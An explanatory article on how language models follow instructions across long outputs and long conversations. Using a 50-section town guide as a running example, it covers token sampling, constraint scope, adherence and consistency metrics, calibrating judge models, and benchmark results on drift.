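# Keeping a language model to its instructions over a long output

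## How a model writes step by step, and what it means to keep an instruction

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, estimating at each step which piece is likely to come next. People use chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, for long manuals, reports, software projects and conversations of several hundred exchanges. Their requests usually include instructions about form and content. In a long output, a model may follow an instruction for several pages and then drop it, or state a fact on page two and contradict it on page thirty. Researchers measure how often this happens and look for ways to prevent it.

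A request for a 50-section town guide illustrates most of the difficulties of keeping a model to its instructions. The model must deliver the guide as JSON, a text format that divides a document into named fields so that other software can read it. Each section must be 150 to 200 words long, every fifth section must name a bus route, the text must never use the second person ("you"), and the town's founding date must be the same wherever it appears. A capable model can meet any one of these demands in a single paragraph, but meeting all of them across 50 sections in one pass is harder because of how the model writes.

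### Predicting the next token

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, which puts the guide at roughly 10,000 to 13,000 tokens, not counting JSON punctuation. The count varies with the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying its Claude Opus 4.7 model splits the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, so the guide could reach 18,000.

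Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, define a language model as a probability distribution over complete sequences of tokens, each ending in a special end-of-sequence token. For an output $x$ of $T$ tokens that answers a given prompt, the probability is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(x \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_{<t})$$

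Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is all the output tokens before it. The equation is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. The model computes the factors on the right by assigning a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, given the prompt and the output so far.

The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the text. Suppose the guide has reached the words "From the station," and the model gives "visitors" a probability of 0.55, "the" 0.30 and "you" 0.04, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). On average, one draw in 25 picks "you" and breaks the rule against the second person, even though "visitors" was far more likely and would have kept the rule. The next step starts from a text that contains "you". The process repeats until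 the software draws the end-of-sequence token or the output reaches a length limit.

Users can often adjust how the model samples tokens. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. None of these settings helps when the forbidden word is the most likely one. Some strong models also restrict these settings. According to *Claude Fable 5*, Amazon Web Services' documentation for the model of that name, the temperature must stay at 1.0, top-p must be at least 0.99, and top-k is unavailable.

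### What the model can read, and what it cannot change

Every factor in the product depends on the prompt and all the earlier output. Together these make up the context, which is all the text the model takes as input when it produces the next token. When the model writes section 45, the context still includes the instruction about bus routes, along with the previous 44 sections.

The model uses this text through a mechanism called attention. Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that keeps a hidden state for every token in the context. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. In each layer, the network scores how relevant each position is to each other position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix information from the other positions into the hidden state. A causal mask keeps later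 text from affecting earlier positions. *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) expresses this as a score of minus infinity for every later position, which makes the weight of later text exactly zero. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the newest position into one score per vocabulary token, then converts those scores into probabilities. Software stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens so that each new step does not have to recompute them.

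The model can therefore attend to an instruction at the top of the prompt at every step, but the instruction's influence may weaken as the text grows. The attention weights always add up to one, and by section 45 a twelve-word instruction shares them with some ten thousand tokens of the model's own prose.

The context has a maximum size, called the context window, and Anthropic's *Context windows* states that the response counts toward it. This limit hardly matters for the guide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives almost the same figures, so even an 18,000-token guide uses about a seventh of the permitted output. In a conversation, messages and answers accumulate in the window, but reasoning does not always stay there. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and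 Anthropic's system removes that reasoning from the context on later turns, except while the model is still working through a series of tool calls. If a model there used its reasoning to plan which sections should name which bus route, that plan will be gone from the context at the user's next message unless the model also included it in its answer.

In ordinary generation, a model cannot change what it has already written, so a mistake "can only be followed by more text" (Diab, 2026, *Reviser*). If section 3 dates the town to 1286 and the model's better guess by section 20 is 1268, it can repeat the first date, contradict it, or add a correction, which would look odd in a town guide. Reasoning before the answer eases this limit, because the model can draft and discard text there, but it still writes the answer itself token by token.

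Some models can revise what they have written. Diab's system chooses among cursor actions (insert a token, move, delete, stop) and needs about 1.2 to 1.5 steps for each token it keeps. When it has just typed a token twice, it deletes the repeat with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87, but it rarely catches a wrong word that looks plausible. When three language models compared its continuations of a text with those of an ordinary model of the same size, two preferred the ordinary model. Diffusion models start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several passes. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes how they can mask a doubtful token again and replace it when it no longer fits what follows. Both designs remain the exception. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls autoregressive models, which write from left to right, the dominant paradigm.

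### Three sizes of step

Because the product can group its factors in any way that preserves their order, the same guide is also a product over sections, with $s_k$ for the $k$-th section:

$$p(x \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{k=1}^{50} p(s_k \mid \text{prompt}, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})$$

A generation step is a unit of output that a person or a program can control. It can be a token, a section or a conversational turn. Between tokens, software can change the probabilities before the next token is drawn. Between sections, a program can count the words in the section just finished and have the model rewrite it before going on. Between turns, the user can add a reminder or a complaint.

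How much text to treat as one step depends on the instruction. A single token can break an instruction to avoid the word "you", but a section becomes too long only over many tokens. A section that must name a bus route fails only if it ends without naming one.

### Scope

A constraint is an instruction stated so that an output either meets it or does not. Its scope is the part of the output to which it applies. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for outputs of up to 32,000 tokens, uses three kinds of scope and illustrates them with a 100-floor skyscraper that a model must describe floor by floor. A single instruction applies to one floor, such as an instruction to put an aerial gym on floor 34. A range instruction makes floors 1 to 9 a shopping mall, and a periodic instruction puts a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th up. Many everyday instructions, such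 as not to use the second person, apply to the whole output.

Scopes can also be nested. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a financial report whose executive summary must contain a "Highlights" subsection consisting of a single sentence that mentions "YoY" (year on year). A program that searches the whole report for "YoY" would pass a report that mentions it elsewhere but has no executive summary. Nesting is common. Mao and Chen examined 1,232 prompt templates from software projects on GitHub, and of the 606 that prescribed a structured format, 68% had at least one level of nesting.

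The town guide mixes these cases:

| Requirement | Scope | Smallest unit that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | Whole output | One token, such as a stray quotation mark |
| 150 to 200 words | Each section separately | One section |
| A bus route | Sections 5, 10, 15 and so on to 50 | One section |
| No second person | Whole output | One token |
| Same founding date | Every mention of the date | Two mentions that disagree |

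### Adherence and content consistency

Adherence is the share of constraints that an output meets, or the share of individual checks that it passes. These two measures can differ widely. Excluding the founding date, the guide has four constraints, which expand into 111 checks: one for the JSON, 50 for length, 50 for the second person and 10 for bus routes. If the model omits the bus route in section 35 and does everything else right, the output meets three of the four constraints (75%) and passes 110 of the 111 checks (99%). A reported adherence figure means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses. Drift is a fall in adherence as an output or a conversation grows longer.

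The founding date is a matter of content consistency, which is the absence of contradictions between parts of the same output. Checking consistency means comparing section 3 with section 20, while checking adherence means comparing the output with the instructions. The two overlap if the prompt supplies the year, because each mention can then be compared with the prompt. If the prompt leaves the year to the model, later mentions are compared with the first. A guide that gives the same wrong year 12 times is consistent and may also pass all 111 checks, because whether the year is true is a separate question from both consistency and adherence.

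### How small failure rates add up

Suppose each section of the guide meets all its constraints with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then all $n$ sections comply with probability $p^n$. For 50 sections, this is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$ when $p = 0.98$ and $0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$ when $p = 0.999$.

With $p = 0.98$, 98% of sections comply and guides average one faulty section each, but nearly two in three guides contain at least one fault. A human reader may forgive one section of 210 words, but a publisher whose software rejects any guide with a fault would lose most of its guides.

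Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless result falls to some level $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For an even chance ($s = 0.5$), the guide can have about 34 sections at $p = 0.98$ and about 693 at $p = 0.999$. Raising $p$ by 1.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible guide about twenty times longer. Tests on short outputs can easily miss such a small difference in $p$.

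The arithmetic misleads when the step is too small. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, discuss a well-known argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun: if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token text is entirely right only 37% of the time, and longer texts are hopeless. On that reckoning no model could ever finish the guide. Arbuzov and colleagues reply that the error rate is far from uniform. Grammar and the preceding words nearly dictate most tokens, and in the studies they cite only 5 to 10% depend on distant context. They propose separate error rates for the two groups, $e_{\text{key}}$ for the $k$ tokens that depend on distant context and a much smaller $e_{\text{non}}$ for the rest:

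$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $n$ is now the number of tokens. They present this as a synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark. The basic point holds for the guide regardless, since only a few places in each section decide whether it names a bus route. Counting by section is closer to the way constraints fail.

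Independence is the weaker assumption, and real outputs do not satisfy it. Errors cluster, partly because errors already in the context make further errors more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found in models that answer without reasoning first. If ten guides have ten faulty sections among their 500, compliance is again 98%. All ten guides are flawed if each has one faulty section, but only one is flawed if it has all ten. The average therefore doesn't show how often a whole guide is correct, which has to be measured by counting whole guides.

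### Where control can act

Anyone who can prompt a model can use the first two points below. The third depends on what the provider makes available. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supports structured outputs, which hold a response to a prescribed format. The last two generally require access to the network.

- **The prompt:** the wording of the instructions, their position and how often they recur.
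- **The plan:** an outline or record of facts that exists before the prose, such as the founding year and a list of which sections name which bus route.
- **The token probabilities:** changes to the distribution before each draw, for example setting the probability of every token that would break the JSON to zero.
- **The internal activations:** changes to the hidden state during generation, usually by adding a fixed vector.
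- **The training:** changes to the network's parameters that make it more likely to keep instructions in the first place.

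## Turning instructions into checks

Before anyone can judge whether the town guide kept its instructions, each instruction has to become a test with a definite outcome. The procedure has five steps:

1. Rewrite each instruction as a yes-or-no test with a stated scope.
2. Choose a checker for each test. Use a program where one can decide the matter, and otherwise a judge model, which is a language model that decides whether an output meets a constraint.
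3. Record where in the output each test applies, so that a missing bus route shows up as a failure in section 35 and not just somewhere in the guide.
4. Run the same prompt several times.
5. Report both the share of tests passed and the share of outputs with no failure.

### Writing the tests

Turning an instruction into a check requires decisions that the instruction left open. A ban on the second person could mean that "you", "your" and "yourself" never occur, which a program can check by searching. It could also rule out "Turn left at the church", which addresses the reader without using any of those words. A quoted sign reading "Mind your head" would fail the word search, though the publisher may not object to it. For the length limit, someone has to decide whether a section's title counts and whether "twelfth-century" is one word or two.

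In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) asks that a test be atomic, meaning that it has one outcome, allows no partial credit and contains no smaller requirements that an output could meet separately. An instruction to name a bus route and its nearest stop therefore needs two tests.

Some tests are easier to grade when their author fixes the right answer first. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built this way for outputs of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. In one of its seven tasks, a script generates a sales table, the questions that a report on the table must answer, and the correct answers, so the checker only has to look for those answers in the report. The best of 23 models scored 54.56%. The guide's publisher can do the same by deciding in advance that section 5 names route 12 and section 10 names route 7, and putting that list in the prompt. Without the list,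 a checker has to decide whether "the old number 9, withdrawn in 1974" counts as naming a route.

The tests for the guide could then look like this:

| Instruction | Test | Checker | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | The output parses and holds 50 sections, numbered 1 to 50 | Program | 1 |
| 150 to 200 words | The section's body has 150 to 200 words, split at spaces | Program | 50 |
| No second person | The section contains no form of "you" | Program | 50 |
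| Bus routes | The section names the route assigned to it | Program | 10 |
| Same founding date | All statements of the founding year agree | Judge model and program | 1 |

The founding date adds a 112th check. A town guide also contains other years, such as the year the railway opened, and a program alone would confuse them with the founding year. A judge model can pick out the sentences that date the founding, and a program can then compare the years in them.

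### What programs can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made program-checked instructions a standard way to test models. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum word count, a forbidden word or an answer without commas. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts and PaLM 2 Small in 43.1%. GPT-5 later reached 95.9%, so the original test no longer separates strong models well.

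Checking programs also make mistakes. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a plain text search misses it because of the asterisks around it. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, for which they remove such marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and pass the response if any version passes. But the loose score can also pass a response that breaks an instruction, such as one that is too long until its first line is removed. For the guide, the checker should be as strict as the publisher's own software, so if that software rejects JSON wrapped in a code block, the checker should too.

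Checkers can also contain errors. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found an IFEval prompt that required at least six uses of the letter "o", while the program tested for fewer than six. Another prompt required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas. A simple safeguard is to write a few sections by hand, including one of 149 words and one of 150, and see whether the checker sorts them correctly.

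### Finding the right part of the output

IFEval applies every test to the whole response, so it cannot handle nested scopes. For each of the 600 prompts in IFHierBench, Mao and Chen supply a program that locates the part of the output each constraint governs, then tests that part. If the program cannot find the part, the constraint and everything nested inside it fail.

GPT-5.5 met every constraint in 86.7% of the prompts without nesting, but in only 49.3% of those with one level and 35.3% of those with three. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 78.7% to 22.7%, and the other five models scored 6% or less at three levels. GPT-5.5's further drop between one level and three is probably due at least partly to the larger number of constraints in deeper prompts, since the share of individual constraints it met rose from 59.8% to 66.9%.

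Tying a constraint to one part of a document can even make it easier to keep. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) scored documents mainly by the share of constraints they met. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint applied to a named section and 0.71 when all of them applied to the whole document. The test took its sections from an outline in the prompt, so it resembles the town guide more than a stack of nested formats does.

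Almost every other check applies to something inside the guide's JSON, so under Mao and Chen's rule one stray quotation mark would fail them all at once. That score is right for a publisher whose software would reject the file, but it doesn't measure the prose. It helps to record the strict result, then repair the quotation mark and score the sections again as a separate diagnosis. Each section should also include its own number. Otherwise, if the model skips section 12, the checker will look for every later bus route in the wrong place.

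### How judge models err

Judge models tend to be too generous. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) used both programs and GPT-4o to check whether answers met all their instructions. With five instructions, the programs passed 57.4% of the answers and GPT-4o passed 81.5%. With ten, the programs passed 21.3% and GPT-4o passed 65.7%. GPT-4o therefore missed more than half of the decline, since its pass rate fell by 16 percentage points while the programs' fell by 36. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and many of the instructions involved counting, which programs do better. The result is a strong reason not to use a judge for word counts, but weaker evidence about how well newer judges assess content.

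Goldstein and colleagues tested how well language models judge whether a response meets a constraint on its content. People labelled 305 pairs of a constraint and a response. The response met the constraint in 227 pairs and violated it in 78. When Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, was given the full prompt and the whole document, it accepted 292 of the 305 responses and caught only 10 of the 78 violations. When it was given only the text that the constraint governed, it caught 33 violations and still accepted 221 of the 227 good responses. Qwen2.5-32B, also given the shorter text, caught 49 violations but rejected 96 good responses.

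Whoever checks the guide should therefore send the judge one section and one test at a time. Even so, the better judge in this comparison missed more than half of the violations. Goldstein and colleagues used that judge for their benchmark, so their content scores are probably somewhat too high.

### Calibrating a judge

The remedy is to measure the judge's errors and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. It yields two numbers. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of violations that it rejects. If the true share of good outputs is $\theta$, the judge will accept a share

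$$a = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected estimate:

$$\theta = \frac{a + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

When given only the relevant text, Gemma had a sensitivity of 0.974 and a specificity of 0.423. If a judge with those error rates accepted 90% of the guide's sections, the corrected estimate of the share that follow the instructions would be about 81%. Because the specificity was estimated from 78 violations, it could be anywhere from about 32% to 53%, which alone moves the corrected share between roughly 75% and 85%. When sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 1, the judge accepts good and bad outputs at nearly the same rate, and no correction can make its verdicts useful.

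The calibration set needs enough failures. If 5% of sections break a constraint, 100 sections chosen at random will contain about five violations, too few to estimate specificity. Deliberately bad examples can supply more. *SEQUOR* (2026), for example, tested its judges on answers written to satisfy or violate a constraint. However, deliberate violations may be easier to spot than a model's own narrow failures.

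Each method for writing the guide may also need its own calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one set by default, because a judge can make different errors on different models' outputs. For instance, if one method produces smoother prose, the judge may miss more of its violations, and the method will look better than it is.

### Repeating and rewording the prompt

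A single guide shows only one of many possible results. Goldstein and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt and averaged their scores. Running the same prompt ten times would give ten results for each of the guide's checks.

Users also phrase the same request in different ways. To test how models handle this, Dong and colleagues turned IFEval into IFEval++ by adding nine variants of each prompt. Three reword the prompt, three add a harmless extra constraint, and three slightly alter the constraint or the task, such as asking for "around 450 words" instead of at least 400. A model gets credit only if it passes the original and all nine variants. GPT-5's score dropped from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4%, a relative fall of 18.3%. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, dropped from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative fall of 61.8%.

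Some of this drop occurs because the model has to succeed ten times. Dong and colleagues measured that part by running the original prompts ten times each on four models. Llama-3.3-70B passed 92.1% of the prompts in a single run, 85.6% in all ten identical runs, and 71.0% across all ten versions, so the variants lowered the pass rate more than chance variation between runs did. Rewording alone had relatively little effect. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases. A publisher who will reuse one fixed prompt mainly needs repeated runs, but a publisher should also test variants if staff write their own prompts.

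### Two scores

Suppose that $m$ runs each undergo $n$ checks, and that $s_{ij}$ is 1 if run $i$ passes check $j$ and 0 if it fails. The two scores are

$$\text{share of checks passed} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{share of flawless outputs} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

The product equals 1 only if the run passes every check. Constraints with many checks dominate the share of checks passed, so that share needs to be broken down by constraint. A guide that never names a bus route but gets everything else right still passes 102 of its 112 checks, or 91%. To keep high scores from hiding a low one, Xiao and colleagues combine partial scores with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest score. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

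Instructions need to be tested together in the full prompt, because multiplying success rates from separate tests is a poor way to predict how often a model will follow them all. Harada and colleagues tried this with ten instructions, and their predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average. The error fell to 2 points when they used success rates measured with all ten instructions in the prompt.

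### What ten runs can show

Suppose section 30 keeps to its length limit in 7 of 10 runs. The observed rate is 70%, but ten runs leave wide uncertainty about the true rate. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is now the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat{p} = 0.7$ and $n = 10$, it runs from about 40% to 89%. Even ten successes in ten runs would be compatible with a true rate of 72%.

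Suppose a second method, such as repeating the length limit before each section, succeeds in 9 of 10 runs. Its interval is about 60% to 98%, which overlaps heavily with the first method's. If the methods were equally good and 16 of the 20 runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 58% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 90%, an experimenter needs about 62 runs of each method.

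Singling out section 30 because it did badly is also a problem. Even if all 50 sections had a true success rate of 90%, we would expect three or four of them to succeed in seven runs or fewer. Only new runs can show whether section 30's true rate is lower.

Pooling the sections gives more data, but less than the number of checks suggests, because checks within one guide tend to pass or fail together. Kutomanov cites work showing that related test items can make the true standard error about three times as large as the usual formula gives. In that case, the 500 length checks in ten guides would carry about as much information as 56 independent ones. It is safer to compute one score per guide and use the variation between guides to judge whether the methods differ.

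## How adherence changes with length, turns and number of instructions

Adherence can fall as a single output grows longer, as a conversation continues, and as more instructions apply at once. Benchmarks are usually designed to vary one of these, but the others often change with it. A 500-section document gives a model more chances to break a rule than a 50-section one. A user who adds a rule every five turns lengthens both the conversation and the list of rules. It helps to check what else changed before attributing a fall in adherence to length.

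### Length of a single output

In 2024, Wu and colleagues used LongGenBench to make an early measurement of adherence over long outputs. Ten models wrote diaries, menus, skyscraper designs and city plans, part by part, in versions of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Each prompt contained five instructions for single parts, one for a range of parts and one periodic instruction. Adherence was best in the opening parts, fell visibly once the output passed 4,000 tokens (about section 17 in the town guide), and kept falling towards 16,000. Periodic instructions, like the guide's rule about bus routes, had the lowest adherence of the three kinds.

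Many models also failed to finish. Qwen2-72B wrote 94.3% of the required parts in the shorter version and 66.2% in the longer one, and the share of all instructions it met fell from 24.0% to 17.4%. But within the parts it wrote, the share of instructions met rose slightly, from 25.5% to 27.5%. This share rose for every model that attempted both lengths, probably because a model that stops early writes mainly the opening parts, where adherence is best. A lower total score can therefore come from missing text as well as from drift, and these need different remedies.

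About 45% of the long outputs were highly repetitive. Skill at reading long texts only partly predicted skill at writing them. The models' scores at 16,000 tokens correlated at 0.51 with their scores on RULER, a test of finding information in long inputs. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 4,000-token mark is not a reliable basis for planning today.

A word count is a simpler requirement. For *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the researchers combined 360 tasks with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). They gave the resulting 10,800 prompts to 26 models. For exact lengths, the score depends on the relative deviation $d$ from the target:

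$$d = \frac{L_{\text{output}} - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}, \qquad \text{score} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5d} & \text{if } d < 0 \\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{if } d \geq 0 \end{cases}$$

The formula penalises short outputs more heavily than long ones because a user can delete surplus text. It is also strict. If the guide's target were 175 words per section, a section of 150 words would score 49 and one of 200 words 75, although the publisher accepts both.

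OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average score for exact lengths, at 75.4, and 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40. A score of 40 corresponds to an output 18% too short or 46% too long. "At most" limits were much easier, and 19 models averaged above 90, but a model can meet such a limit by writing little. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked for at least 32,768 words, or as many as the model could produce if its limit was lower. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, met the requirement even in the longest tenth of their outputs.

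Neither benchmark reports how much the length varies when the same prompt runs again. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, therefore ran each prompt of their benchmark, VOLTBench, five times. With $L_i$ as the length of run $i$, $\mu$ as the mean length and $N = 5$, they calculate:

$$\text{LSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(L_i - \mu)^2}, \qquad \text{LVC} = \frac{\text{LSD}}{\mu}$$

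$$\text{MLA} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{\mu - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}\right|\right) \times 100$$

LSD is the standard deviation of the length in words, and LVC expresses it as a share of the mean so that short and long outputs can be compared. MLA measures how close the mean comes to the target. Because MLA uses only the mean, a model that wrote nothing in half its runs and twice the target in the other half would score 100. The three numbers need to be read together, as the results for a 100-section task show (the MLA scores imply a target of 20,000 words):

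| Model | Mean words | LVC | MLA | Mean sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 4.8% | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 6.0% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 9.3% | 20.7 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 31.6% | 45.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most consistent model in the test, but only because it stopped after two sections every time. LongWriter-8B, a small model trained for long outputs, came closest to the target but varied far more. When He and colleagues asked for up to 50 sections, models failed about half the time. Every model failed when asked for more than 50. Some stopped early, and others skipped from the first few sections to the last.

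VOLTBench also sets local constraints, which require a particular section to begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword and keep to a given theme. In the 500-section version, 100 sections carried such constraints, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 sections than when asked for 200. No model completed a 500-section request, so missing sections probably explain much of the loss, and the figure of 40 does not measure drift alone.

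The paper appeared in 2026, but most of the models in it are from 2024 and early 2025. The newest, Qwen3-8B, is a small open-weight model. The paper's results are therefore poor evidence of how a current leading model would handle a 50-section guide.

### Turns in a conversation

*SEQUOR* covers much longer conversations than most earlier tests. It contains 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, built from 200 simulated users and 1,446 constraints that its developers extracted from real chats. The constraints concern language, style, format and quantities. In each conversation they follow one of five patterns, which the developers call regimes:

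- **Single:** one constraint applies from the first turn onwards.
- **Tuples:** three constraints apply from the first turn onwards.
- **Add:** the user starts with one constraint and adds another every five or ten turns, up to three.
- **Replace:** a new constraint takes the place of the old one every five or ten turns.
- **Everything:** constraints accumulate or replace one another at random points.

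A turn counts as correct if the response meets every constraint in force at that point. Because each turn has its own score, a model with a constant failure rate would produce a flat line, however long the conversation. The lines sloped downwards for the ten open-weight models and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall:

| Regime | Average fall over all models, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
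|---|---|---|
| Single | 26% | At most 12% |
| Tuples | 38% | 25% |
| Add | 63% | 40% |
| Everything | 27% | 9% |

The two columns are easy to confuse because the abstract's figures of 11%, 40% and 9% appear to describe the best model, while much of the paper discusses averages.

The 63% fall in the Add regime also overstates drift, because a response has to meet one constraint at turn 1 and three at turn 50. The 38% for Tuples is a fairer estimate, since three constraints apply throughout. Even so, introducing constraints gradually did some harm of its own. Once the third constraint was added, at turn 11 or turn 21, accuracy in the Add regime dropped below that in the Tuples regime, although both now required three constraints.

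Some models also could not read the whole conversation, because the software dropped the oldest turns when the history outgrew the model's context window. In the Single and Tuples regimes, the dropped turns could include the constraints themselves. This cannot explain the 27% fall in the Everything regime, where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns. Errors by the judge model are a smaller concern. The judge wrongly rejected about 12% of good answers in a calibration test, but if that rate is the same at every turn, it lowers scores throughout the conversation without causing them to decline from turn to turn.

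In the Replace regime, average accuracy returned to the high level of the first turn each time the user replaced a constraint, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore did not by itself stop models from following a new instruction. After a replacement, though, accuracy tended to fall faster than it had after the first turn.

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents EvolIF, a benchmark in which each conversation continues until the model fails three turns in a row. A simulated user adds, changes and withdraws constraints, switches topic and returns to earlier topics. Ten models went through 150 such dialogues. On average, GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns, met every constraint in 14.1 of them, and had a longest unbroken run of 8.8. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 11.4 fully correct turns, and Llama 4 Maverick had the fewest, at 3.9.

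These figures suggest that failures come in clusters. GPT-5 got 73% of its turns fully right. If each turn had been an independent trial with that success rate, three failures in a row would take about 68 turns to occur on average:

$$E[\text{turns}] = \frac{1 - q^3}{(1-q)\,q^3} \approx 68 \quad \text{for } q = 0.27$$

Even with every dialogue cut off at turn 50, the average would be about 36 turns, nearly twice what GPT-5 achieved. Either some dialogues were much harder than others, or a failure made the next one more likely. Jia and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of failed turns followed by a correct one, and found that no model reached 30%. The stopping rule lowers this share because every completed dialogue ends in a run of failures. It also affects the survival curves. The number of active dialogues fell most steeply at turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, and the first drop comes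 almost as soon as the rule allows a dialogue to end.

Ma and Liu (2025) report contrary evidence in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. They began a conversation with 12 facts and rules, such as the codename of a project. In every turn after that, they added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text and asked for a summary or an answer that depended on the original facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when the experiment stopped at turn 142, and a DeepSeek model had all 12 right after 200 turns. When the user tried to rename the project, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

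The test mostly measures recall, which is easier than applying a rule to each new piece of writing. GPT-4o also restated the facts in many of its answers, so the context usually contained a recent copy. The conversation may have exceeded the models' context windows. At an average of 600 words per turn, the distracting text alone comes to about 114,000 tokens after 142 turns and 160,000 after 200. GPT-4o has a window of 128,000 tokens, and Ma and Liu only assumed that DeepSeek's was large enough. If the original facts did drop out of the window, the model must have relied on its own summaries of them.

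In another part of the same study, GPT-4o wrote 326 words when told to write a 1,000-word analysis. It wrote 988 with a higher temperature and an added instruction to give as much detail as possible. A model can evidently retain a codename for 142 turns and still miss a length requirement in a single answer, so a memory test cannot replace a test of adherence.

### Number of instructions

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested the largest numbers of instructions in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, using their IFScale benchmark. They asked 20 models from seven providers to write a business report that included every word on a list, and lengthened the list from 10 words to 500. At 500 words, the best model included 68%, or about 340.

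Kutomanov summarises three patterns of decline in adherence. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly flawless up to a critical number of words and then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a steady rate. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, with the steepest losses at the start. A test with a short list can therefore be misleading for models like o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may show no decline until shortly before a large one.

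When models had many instructions, most of their errors were omissions. Distyl AI, where the benchmark's developers work, reports a bias towards earlier instructions. Kutomanov adds that this bias was strongest with lists of 150 to 200 words. Models made few errors with shorter lists, and with the longest lists they made errors throughout.

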